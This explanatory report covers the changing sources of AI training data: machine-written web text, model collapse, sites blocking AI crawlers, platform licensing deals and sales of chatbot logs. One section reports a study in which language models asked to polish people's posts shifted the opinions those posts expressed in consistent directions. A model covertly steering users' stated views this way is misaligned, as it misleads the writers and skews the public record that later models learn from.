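The range Visokay and colleagues give for their overall estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, allows for sampling error and the detector errors they modelled, but the disagreement with Pew suggests that the real uncertainty is much wider. A machine-written share of anything from a tenth to a third seems possible for English pages in a current crawl. The two studies agree much better on the trend, which is upward. In Pew's samples, the flagged share of .com pages rose from about 1% in 2022 to more than 9% in the first half of 2026.

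### Where the machine-written pages are

Machine-written text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. They estimate that 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Mozilla and the Internet Archive, contain machine-written text. In the bottom group, which includes small businesses, local clubs and personal websites, the figure is 27.5%. The two lowest groups account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in machine-written text since 2021. The figure is about 6% for both government and university sites.

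This matters for understanding ordinary people, because many of them publish on small and personal sites. When a dog-walking service lets a chatbot write its home page, the web loses little human conversation. It loses more when a blogger lets a chatbot write her diary, but the estimates do not separate the two cases.

They also provide almost no information about conversation. The 500-character minimum removes single posts, comments and reviews. A long comment thread can pass, but the detector classifies each page as a whole, so it may miss a few machine-written replies. Pages behind logins are not included. It is still unknown how much of the talk on public forums comes from machines.

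The machine-written share of training data also differs from the machine-written share of pages. Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on about 30% of long pages but only 15% of short ones, so it probably makes up a larger share of the words than of the pages. Developers' filters then change that share again. The DCLM filter selects for text resembling GPT-4 conversations, so it could well keep machine-written pages at a higher rate than human ones.

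### A more uniform and more cheerful web

Machine-written pages differ from human ones in ways that could affect what a model learns about people. Dolezal and colleagues converted each page in their sample into a set of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the pages were to each other. Machine-written pages were 33% more similar to one another than human-written pages were. Their positive sentiment scores were also about twice as high, at 0.70 compared with 0.34.

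The team found no significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate or its writing style more uniform, although most Americans in its survey believed that both had happened. The differences in meaning and mood may partly reflect what people use chatbots for. Shops' product pages are cheerful whoever writes them, and people may prefer to write complaints themselves. Whatever the cause, if cheerful pages multiply while the number of complaints stays the same, complaints become a smaller share of a model's training data.

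### When a model edits someone's opinion

A person can also write a post and ask a model to improve it. The post still expresses her view and appears under her name, but the model wrote some of the words. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this editing changes the opinion expressed.

Researchers asked language models to edit Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They then used five classifiers trained on human-labelled posts to score each post before and after editing, from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). They kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, since few people would publish a post that reversed their opinion.

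The edits shifted opinions in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3, for example, pushed posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it pushed them towards "against". Other models showed broadly similar patterns, with a few exceptions too small to distinguish from chance. A more forceful style cannot explain this, because it would make both supporters and opponents sound more extreme, whereas these edits moved the average in one direction.

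The team also asked the models for their own opinions. Across models and topics, these opinions correlated moderately (0.41) with the direction and size of the shift in edited posts, accounting for about 17% of the variation. Atheism was again an exception, because the models expressed positive opinions of it but made posts about it less favourable. A model's stated opinions are therefore an unreliable guide to how it will change other people's writing.

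Small shifts can grow as people read and respond to each other's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by giving each person a new opinion in every round:

new opinion = *λ* × starting opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average opinion in the edited posts they read

Here *λ* is how strongly people hold on to their starting opinion. In the simplest version, the editor turns an opinion *x* into *m·x* + (1 − *m*)*·ν*, where *m* is how much of the writer's own opinion it keeps and *ν* is the opinion it leaves unchanged. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with *λ* = 0.2, *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.8. A single edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.53, but after many rounds people's actual opinions settle at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large as that from a single edit.

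This example assumes that everyone uses the same editor for every post and never rejects its changes. The editing experiment also had no real users, who might notice a shift and undo it. LinkedIn withdrew its feature for improving posts after offering it for more than two years.

The experiment still reveals a problem for training data that counting machine-written pages would not detect. If many people accept edits that shift their text slightly toward the models' views, the public record will overstate how much those people agree with the models. A later model trained on that record will learn the shifted views as human opinion.

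### Model collapse

As machine-written text accumulates, new models increasingly learn from the output of older ones. When this happens repeatedly, quality can gradually decline, which researchers call model collapse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare it to making a photocopy of a photocopy.

A model that trains on another model's output can lose rare information. Suppose one reply in 100 on a health forum mentions an unusual cause of back pain, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. The model then writes 100 replies, and a second model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the unusual cause is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the second model never learns about the cause, and neither will any later model that trains only on the second model's output.

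Common replies also become more or less frequent by chance, but they take much longer to disappear than rare ones. A larger sample slows the loss but does not reverse it. Repeated training on model output therefore tends to remove unusual experiences and minority opinions first, and later models produce a narrower range of text.

Keeping human text in the training data limits the damage. If the original human replies make up half of every new training set, at least 0.5% of the replies in each set will mention the unusual cause, however many generations of models follow. Each model also learns directly from the same human replies, so the errors of earlier models cannot build up indefinitely.

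Developers are in a fairly good position to do this, because they can reuse crawls from before 2022. People also choose which machine-written text to publish and sometimes correct it, which makes the web a better source than raw model output. Dolezal and colleagues expect little effect on post-training, which mostly uses newly made data. They add that it is unclear whether collapse occurs when the text comes from many models, as it does on the web, or only when one family of models trains on its own output.

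Complete collapse therefore seems unlikely while developers keep their archives, but an archive cannot replace the conversations that people now have with chatbots. A forum thread from 2019 can preserve the unusual cause of back pain, but not how patients feel about a treatment introduced in 2025.

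## Websites that block AI crawlers

Website owners can block AI crawlers from collecting public conversations. Owners began doing this in large numbers after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its training crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt. Most studies of this blocking concern news publishers, and few examine forums in any detail.

### Ways to close a site

A rule in robots.txt is the most common barrier and the weakest. These two lines refuse GPTBot the whole site:

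```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Such a rule covers only the crawler it names, so the owner has to know what each company calls its crawler. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, found that 4.5% of the websites they audited refused "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise, but left out ClaudeBot, its actual crawler. An owner can avoid the problem by refusing all crawlers, but that turns away search engines too.

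Terms of service can forbid things that a traditional robots.txt file cannot express, such as training AI on pages that search engines may still index. Most crawlers ignore these terms, but they may give the owner grounds to sue. In the European Union, machine-readable files also carry legal weight. EU copyright law lets companies mine any page they can lawfully read unless the rightholder has opted out "by machine-readable means" (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs.

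A server can also refuse to send the page. The simplest method is to check the name each visiting program gives and block any program whose name is on a list. This stops a crawler that ignores robots.txt, but not one that gives a false name. Some sites therefore block the network addresses that crawlers are known to use. Many sites leave the blocking to a company such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors.

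A login is stronger still, and so is a paywall, unless it is one of those that depend on JavaScript.

### Whether crawlers obey

The main training crawlers obeyed robots.txt in tests from 2025, but the results leave some doubt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) summarises one of these tests as finding only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because other programs had used the bots' names.

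Compliance is worse among fetchers, the programs that open a page when a chatbot's user asks about it. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) cites the company TollBit's finding that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that the site had disallowed. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the statement that its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, obeys robots.txt, reasoning that a visit requested by a user is not automated crawling. Anthropic, by contrast, committed all three of its bots to obeying robots.txt in February 2026. Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots in 2025, after documenting crawlers that posed as an ordinary browser.

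A fetched page does not go straight into a training corpus, which limits how much these violations matter for training. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' chats, text from a site that refused GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User can enter the training data indirectly, as part of a conversation.

### The first year of blocking

Longpre's team audited 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources, and the team chose the other 10,000 at random. They used copies from the Internet Archive to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

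In mid-2023, robots.txt rules restricted about 1% of the text in each corpus. By April 2024, they restricted about 5% of C4's tokens and 28% of the tokens from its largest and best-maintained sources. Terms of service that prohibited crawling or AI use covered 45% of C4, give or take about 15 percentage points.

The robots.txt figures include all of a site's text if the site fully blocks at least one crawler from a group that includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Among C4's largest sources, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, while sites that blocked Common Crawl held 13.3%. A new corpus built from Common Crawl would therefore have lost about half the share of this text given by the headline figure.

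The restricted text was still in C4, whose pages date from April 2019, and developers who hold a copy can keep using it. The audit measured how much of that text a crawler that obeys websites' restrictions could no longer collect again, so the restrictions mainly limit access to new writing.

### Which sites block

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million most-visited websites, which account for 95% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser. They also examined 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and 15,200 domains for which an earlier study had measured the audience's politics.

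| Group of sites | Share that fully block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Top 100,000 | 13.4% |
| Top thousand | 25.2% |
| News outlets, all | 34.2% |
| News outlets with high factual reporting | 55.4% |
| News outlets with mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| News outlets with low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Domains with a politically balanced audience | 18.5% |
| Domains with a strongly Democratic audience | 7.3% |
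| Domains with a strongly Republican audience | 7.0% |

Only 4.0% of the top million websites block Google's search crawler, so most owners who block GPTBot still want people to find their pages. CCBot, the crawler that matters most for public corpora, is blocked on 9.5% of sites. More than 14% of entertainment sites and of news and politics sites block GPTBot, compared with 4.0% of online shops.

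The audience scores come from a 2018 study that matched half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and recorded which sites their owners shared. A score of −1 means only Democrats shared a site, and a score of 1 means only Republicans did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call a domain balanced if it scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and hyperpartisan otherwise. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, balanced and hyperpartisan domains blocked CCBot at nearly the same low rate, 2.6% and 3.0%, so the gap between them developed later.

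By Media Bias/Fact Check's labels, 58.0% of neutral outlets block GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Classified by their audiences' politics, left- and right-leaning outlets block at about the same rate. Blocking is most common in the political centre by both measures, but whether one side loses more text than the other depends on the measure.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a similar divide between 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallow at least one of 63 AI crawlers, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Old copies of the files show that the reputable share rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60% in May 2025. The misinformation share rose only from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period.

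This support is less independent than it seems, because Steinacker-Olsztyn's team also took its labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. If the site's reviewers tend to rate large, conventional publishers highly, both studies may partly measure which outlets have lawyers and technical staff. But popularity alone does not appear to explain the gap. Of the 14 misinformation sites the team could reach among the 10,000 most popular websites, 10 did not fully block any AI crawler.

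The team also tested whether servers turn crawlers away. They requested each site's home page under an ordinary name and then under the names of Anthropic's crawlers, changing nothing else. Under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused a request they had accepted under the ordinary name. The rates were nearly equal even though very few misinformation sites name ClaudeBot in robots.txt, so comparing robots.txt files alone exaggerates how open misinformation sites are. But even if no misinformation site used both methods, only about a third would refuse AI crawlers, well below the reputable sites' rate for robots.txt alone.

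### The measured change in FineWeb

Sites that block CCBot should drop out of later releases of FineWeb, which consists of filtered Common Crawl pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of tokens from hyperpartisan domains rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. These figures use the audience scores and presumably cover only text from domains that have one, since most of the web does not.

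The same paper reports other measures of partisan text, which also show increases but of different sizes. By Media Bias/Fact Check's labels, the hyperpartisan right's share rose from 19.3% to 24.8% and the hyperpartisan left's from 18.9% to 22.4%. Comparing the periods before and after 2023 gives much larger relative increases, of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti decline to infer that blocking caused the rise, but a rough calculation shows that it could have caused most of it. Suppose that in 2020, 277 of every 1,000 tokens came from partisan domains and 723 from balanced ones. If 7% of the partisan text and 18.5% of the balanced text is then blocked, about 258 partisan tokens and 589 balanced ones remain. The partisan share becomes 258/847, or 30.4%, close to the 31.0% they measured.

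The calculation assumes that sites that block crawlers publish as much as sites that don't. It also applies blocking rates for GPTBot to a corpus that depends on CCBot, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report similar results for both. The agreement could also be a coincidence. Partisan sites may have published more in 2025 than in 2020, or Common Crawl may have visited them more often, and comparing two releases cannot rule out either explanation.

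The share of tokens from outlets rated "high" for factual reporting also fell, from 0.46% to 0.26%. This is a large relative drop in a very small part of the corpus.

The educational quality of FineWeb has risen by one measure, despite fears that it would decline. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release since 2015 with the same model that selects text for FineWeb-Edu. The share of text that passed the threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. More than 20% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu took from popular sites before 2024 came from domains that now refuse CCBot access to those pages, so other pages evidently made up for the loss, at least by this measure. The score measures how instructive a passage is, though, and a corpus can become more instructive while representing public opinion less accurately.

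### What blocking costs a publisher

Publishers that block AI crawlers may lose readers, which would give some of them a reason to stop blocking. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 newspaper websites, about three quarters of which blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point from mid-2023. Because these newspapers started blocking in different weeks, Zhao and Berman could compare the traffic of each with that of newspapers that had not blocked yet or never did.

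Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking, with a 95% range from less than 1% to about 13% in the main traffic data. A smaller panel that records only human browsing gave a similar estimate, but its range includes no change. Zhao and Berman also assigned false blocking dates at random, 50 times in each of three designs. In two designs, no false date was followed by a fall as large as the real one. The third, limited to newspapers that never blocked, gave much noisier results.

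The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and Zhao and Berman found no fall among publishers ranked 101st to 500th by traffic. They suggest that chatbots mention a newspaper less once it blocks them, so fewer people think of visiting it. Their main analysis stops before May 2024, when Google began placing AI summaries above its search results, and the harm from blocking may have changed since then.

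Some newspapers unblocked AI crawlers in 2024, but the share of reputable news sites that block them kept rising into 2025, so a loss of readers has not reversed the trend. There is no evidence that blocking harms small forums.

### Network providers and new signals

Many website owners get their robots.txt rules from their hosting company, shop platform or network provider. That company's default settings can allow or block AI crawlers on thousands of sites at once.

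Cloudflare handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains. It introduced a one-click block on AI bots for its customers and, since July 2025, has asked the owners of new sites whether they want to use it. This left open how to treat crawlers that collect pages for both search and training. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, 2026) announced Cloudflare's response in July 2026. The company would sort AI traffic into search, training and "agents" acting for a user. From 15 September, it would block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot on any site whose owner refused training, unless the owner chose otherwise.

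Cloudflare relaxed the plan in August, before it took effect, saying that such mixed crawlers could keep their access if their operators met four conditions. According to PPC Land, operators must obey a no-training rule in robots.txt, let site owners opt out of AI summaries, show which pages they made available for training, and demonstrate publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's place in search results. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), published on 15 September, announced a shared arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs. Microsoft plans to have Bing honour the robots.txt rule from early 2027.

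The defaults for new customers are now less restrictive than those Cloudflare planned in July. If an owner says that the site earns money from advertising, Cloudflare disallows training unless the owner changes the setting. Other new sites start with no restrictions. A new patients' forum would therefore disallow training by default if it were funded by adverts, but not if it ran on donations.

About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). Blocks on Cloudflare's own network previously didn't appear in robots.txt, so surveys of those files probably missed many of these sites. Cloudflare is now converting the blocks into robots.txt rules, so the next surveys may show a jump in refusals even if no site owners have changed their minds.

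Cloudflare also promotes a newer type of rule, called Content Signals, which lists permitted uses instead of naming crawlers. The line "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" allows a page to appear in search but not to be used for AI training. In July 2026, Cloudflare began testing an extra field that specifies how much of a page a bot may keep or reproduce.

Lawenda's survey shows how quickly a default can spread such a signal. In October 2026 he checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Most of the Czech opt-outs came from the online-shop platform Shoptet, which had added the Content Signals line to its customers' files in late summer. Without Shoptet's file, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%.

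In the survey, settings that refuse AI training were active on 60% to 95% of a provider's sites when they were on by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch them on. Few owners, then, change their provider's default. It is an open legal question whether such a default counts as the rightholder's decision under EU law.

Common Crawl still collects pages from Shoptet's shops because a Content Signals line, unlike a block, does not prohibit crawling. The opt-out takes effect only if the developers who later filter the archive look for the signal and respect it.

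Few sites use other signals. Fewer than 0.2% of the top million sites use a "noai" tag, and TDMRep, a protocol designed for text mining, appeared on at most 173 sites in any of Lawenda's five countries. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes another file that would combine consent with payment, describes earlier files as "declarations with nothing behind them". That is too harsh on robots.txt, but it fits the newer files so far.

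### Forums and personal sites

These studies provide much more evidence about publishers than about personal conversation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti group forums with webmail and chat services, so their results don't include a rate for forums alone. Zhao and Berman studied only newspapers in detail, and Steinacker-Olsztyn's team studied only sites that present themselves as news.

The best evidence on forums is still the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, which found that news sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the new restrictions. News sites accounted for far more than the other two. By April 2024, nearly 45% of the news text from the largest sources was off limits to at least one AI crawler, up from 3% a year earlier. Forums and social media made up 11.8% of the 2,000 largest sources but only 1.6% of randomly chosen domains. They supplied about 5% of C4's tokens and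 15% of Dolma's, with wide margins of error. The team expected corpora that respect robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media and towards the websites of shops and organisations.

Small sites have mostly stayed open to AI crawlers. In the audit, 3.4% of the random domains had a restrictive robots.txt file, compared with 26.5% of the largest sources. Two years later, Lawenda also found that popular sites opted out more often, at 3.6 to 13 times the rate of the rest. Blogs supplied about 23% of C4's tokens, and crawlers can probably still reach most blogs and small message boards that people run themselves.

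Surveys based on Common Crawl somewhat understate the share of small sites that opt out, because sites that block its crawler, CCBot, tend to disappear from the lists researchers draw from its archive. Lawenda checked this against a random sample of 10,000 registered Slovak domains. Of the reachable sites on Common Crawl's list, 2.94% opted out, compared with 4.78% of those missing from it. The list-based figure missed about a third of the country's opt-outs.

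Many newspapers let readers comment under articles, and blocking crawlers from the whole site also blocks them from these conversations. If balanced and reliable outlets block most often, crawlers miss comments from those outlets' readers more often than comments under partisan articles. No study appears to have measured this, or to have compared what people say on forums that block crawlers with what they say on forums that don't.

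Forum members have little say in whether their forum blocks AI crawlers. The patient with back pain may be happy for anyone to read her thread, and may not know that the forum's owner, or the owner's network provider, has blocked AI companies from collecting it. If large forums block crawlers while small ones stay open, models will learn about patients like her mainly from little-known forums, whose members may differ from those on large ones.

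## Who may still train on closed conversation

A forum owner who blocks crawlers can still train a model on the text or sell the text to others. An AI company can get conversation that a public crawler can't collect by buying a licence from the platform, owning the platform, running the chatbot people are talking to, or scraping the pages against the owner's wishes. These methods yield different kinds of conversation. A forum licence provides strangers' replies to one another, while a chatbot's logs contain one person's questions and a machine's answers.

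### Reddit's licences

Reddit is the best-documented seller. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, noticed that Reddit's robots.txt file had disallowed all crawlers from the whole site since about 25 June 2024. A request sent through one of Google's testing tools appeared to return a different file. Willison thought Google's licence for Reddit's data was the likely reason, though nobody had confirmed it.

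That licence dates from early 2024 and lets Google train its models on Reddit's content for a reported $60 million a year, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI signed a similar agreement a few months later, and Particle News cites press estimates of about $60 million a year for each deal. Reddit has disclosed only totals. In January 2024, before the OpenAI agreement, it put the combined value of its licensing contracts at $203 million. It expected more than $66 million from them that year, about 6% of its projected revenue, according to Tunguz's *Selling Data for AI May Be Publishers' Salvation*.

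Licensing has grown since, but advertising has grown faster. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*, reports that Reddit's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million, of which $48 million was "other revenue", which includes licences. At that rate, all of Reddit's licences bring in less than $200 million a year.

Reddit held more than 23 billion posts and comments in autumn 2025 and more than 27 billion a year later, so its members add roughly four billion a year. Google's $60 million comes to only about 1.5 cents for each new post or comment, and it also covers the archive.

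On an earnings call in July, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said buyers use the site's text for training, for post-training "to teach models how to talk", for looking up sources while answering a question, and for building a search index (Reddit, 2026). A Reddit thread can therefore influence an assistant at several stages, and ending a licence would not remove what models have already learned.

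The Google agreement may end. EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2026 that Reddit was considering cutting off Google's access for training. Reddit's complaint is mostly that Google's AI summaries answer questions that used to send people to Reddit. Asked on the call whether Reddit might stop licensing to Google and OpenAI, Huffman said "the range of outcomes is wide". An analyst on the same call expected renewals early in the first quarter of 2027. In October, Reddit still planned to keep licensing its content, according to Fischer's *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (2026).

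### Stack Overflow and the news publishers

Stack Overflow signed deals with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI that May, and did not publish the price of either. The OpenAI deal angered some of the programmers who had written the site's answers for free. Some deleted their best-rated answers or overwrote them with protest messages. Contributors grant the site an irrevocable licence when they post, so they can stop writing but can't withdraw their old answers. Moderators therefore restored the text and suspended some of the accounts. Nobody appears to have counted the deletions, but they probably removed very little from training corpora because moderators reversed them.

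Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow*, found a slight decline in 2024 in discussions of OpenAI's programming tools, which they attribute partly to tensions in the community. This is weak evidence of the protest, because new questions on the whole site fell by about half that year and OpenAI's tools held up better than most subjects. Chen's team also downloaded the site's posts up to January 2025 from the Internet Archive, so for the older answers, at least, OpenAI was paying for convenient access to text that researchers could get for free.

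The big news agreements mostly cover journalism, not conversation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, and in 2025 that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found exceptions for OpenAI's crawlers in some outlets' robots.txt files, but these don't prove that OpenAI trains on the articles. When the *Washington Post* and OpenAI announced their agreement in April 2025, they said it covered summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT's answers.

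Small forums have no one to negotiate for them, but two schemes aim to sell their pages automatically. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other companies backed the first, Really Simple Licensing, in September 2025. A site states its price and conditions, and a clearing house handles the payments. Columbia Journalism Review compares the scheme to the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. Cloudflare began testing the second, "pay per crawl", in July 2025. A crawler that requests a page is sent a price and gets the text only after agreeing to pay. Either scheme could in principle let companies train on a patients' forum again if they are willing to pay, but there is little public evidence so far that small sites earn anything from them.

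### Platforms that train on their own users

A company that owns a platform needs no licence from anyone else to train on the conversations there, though its own terms and privacy law limit what it may use. The three largest cases were broadly similar by the end of 2025.

Meta trains its models on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram, and on what people type to its assistant, Meta AI. It extended this to the European Union in 2025, where people can object through a form. X's terms have allowed training on posts since November 2024, and the AI company xAI bought X in March 2025. X then barred outside developers from using its posts to train large models. In November 2025, LinkedIn extended its training to members in Europe, Canada and Hong Kong, using their profiles and public posts unless they opt out.

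Meta and LinkedIn both exclude private messages from training. Owning the platforms therefore mainly gives them exclusive use of public conversation that rivals may not collect. A status update that only friends can see is in neither Meta's declared training data nor Common Crawl.

Messaging services protect conversation in different ways:

- **WhatsApp** encrypts personal messages from end to end, so Meta has no readable copy to train on. If someone in a family chat puts a question to Meta AI, that message does go to Meta.
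- **Telegram** encrypts only its optional "secret chats" end to end and can technically read the rest. When it announced plans in 2025 to offer xAI's chatbot, its founder, Pavel Durov, said xAI would receive only what users sent to the bot.
- **Slack** has said that it doesn't train generative models on customers' messages without their consent, though it has used customer data for simpler models, such as those that rank search results.
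- **Discord** forbids outside developers to train AI on message content without its permission. The rule doesn't restrict Discord itself.

Only WhatsApp's protection is technical. The others depend on policies, which the company or a later owner can change.

### What chatbot companies keep

Whether a chatbot company may train on its users' conversations depends on a setting that many people never check. The table lists the consumer terms at the end of 2025.

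| Chatbot | Training on personal accounts | If the user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On unless the user switches it off | New chats stay out of training, as do "temporary" chats |
| Claude (Anthropic) | The user has to choose, but the switch starts at "on"; Anthropic then keeps chats for up to five years | Anthropic normally deletes chats from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting them |
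| Gemini (Google) | On for adults while the activity setting is on; Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years | Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours to run the service |

Anthropic was the last of the three to adopt this arrangement. Until autumn 2025, it did not train on ordinary consumer chats by default. All three exclude business customers' chats unless the customer agrees, so work conversations are underrepresented in the logs available for training.

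People with something sensitive to say have more reason to switch training off or open a temporary chat. If they do, even the company that runs the chatbot learns from a selective sample of its own users. This is an inference, because none of the three companies publishes how many people opt out or what they talk about.

### Conversation for sale in bankruptcy

Closed conversations can also be sold. When Spirit Airlines went bankrupt, it auctioned its internal records, and in August 2026 it chose Google's bid of $10 million. The runner-up was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. The sale includes 100 million emails and 500 million records from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program (PPC Land, 2026). It excludes customers' profiles, chats and call recordings, and a contractor must remove identifying details before delivery. But the contract also requires the links between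 records to be kept, which makes the data more useful and the writers easier to identify.

Character.AI's records are far more intimate, because its users talk to invented characters and many have treated them as friends, therapists or romantic partners. According to Futurism, the company and its investors once promoted the commercial advantage of a "closed loop" in which users' messages fed back into its models as training data.

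Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put the platform up for sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale included more than 21 million US accounts with their chat histories, location-related data and the internal risk scores of users the company had flagged. Smirks and Pangs, a company that had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the backer as the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

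The draft contract for Character.AI's $10m sale did not oblige the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. It also depended on a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data and that bankruptcy does not cancel the promise.

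Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own statement, denies that this is a sale "to a data buyer", because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their chats. It also says that accounts of users under 18, and their data, will not transfer. The attorneys general had asked for broader protection that would cover chats people wrote as minors, and the statement leaves unclear what happens to those chats if the user has since turned 18.

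The sale is not final, as the bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The statement does not commit the buyer either to training on the chats or to leaving them out of training. Approval would still leave legal questions open. The law firm Spencer Fane warns that a bankruptcy sale may not override European or Californian privacy law, and that a buyer could still face enforcement.

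The price comes to less than two dollars for each adult US account. Because that also covers the brand, the apps and the models, it is a poor guide to what intimate conversation is worth as training data.

### Scraping and the courts

Companies without a licence can still scrape whatever a site shows to visitors. Reddit says that most unauthorised scraping takes pages people can read without logging in, and in October 2026 it announced that it would become a mainly logged-in site. Huffman told Fischer that he had resisted the change because he believes in the open internet. Reddit will test the change outside the United States first. People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for, so a determined scraper will still be able to collect some pages. The change should make little difference to Common Crawl, since crawlers that obey robots.txt have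 had no access since 2024.

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped the site more than 100,000 times after claiming to have stopped. That October it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping firms, which it accused of taking Reddit posts from Google's results pages. According to the complaint, Reddit staff created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and Perplexity was reproducing its content within hours.

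Reddit's members keep the copyright in what they write, so its case against Anthropic rests mainly on its user agreement and on unfair competition. This weakens the case. In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's complaint against the scraping firm Bright Data, partly because X was trying to use its terms of service to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. By that reasoning, federal copyright law leaves platforms little room to give themselves such control, though other judges don't have to follow the decision.

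Copyright rulings have dealt mostly with books and reference works. US law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", depending partly on whether the new use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. The judge in the Anthropic case did not extend this to the pirated copies the company had kept, and Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. The judge in the Meta case said that training on protected books without permission would often be illegal, but that the authors suing Meta had presented too little evidence of harm to their market.

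In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's summaries of court cases to train a legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling doesn't decide the question for chatbots.

None of these decisions settles whether a company may train a chatbot on forum posts it scraped against the owner's wishes. A court could find the training lawful and still hold the company liable for how it got the text. In Europe, companies also need a legal basis under privacy law for collecting training data. PPC Land reports that data protection authorities concluded in July 2026 that consent will probably not work at this scale, which leaves companies to argue that they have a legitimate interest.

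### Different companies, different samples

Where the patient writes her complaint now largely determines whose models can learn from it:

| Where she writes | Who may train on it |
|---|---|
| A small forum that admits crawlers | Anyone |
| Reddit | Reddit and the companies it licenses, including Google and OpenAI |
| A public Facebook post | Meta |
| Her family's WhatsApp group | Nobody, unless someone passes it to Meta AI |
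| ChatGPT, with training switched on | OpenAI |

These are permissions to train, and no large developer publishes how much of each source it uses. Each company has some conversation that the others lack, so the samples of people they train on are probably becoming more different. Their models may also come to represent people differently, but testing that would require two models that differ only in whether they trained on a particular source, such as licensed Reddit threads. No such comparison appears to exist.

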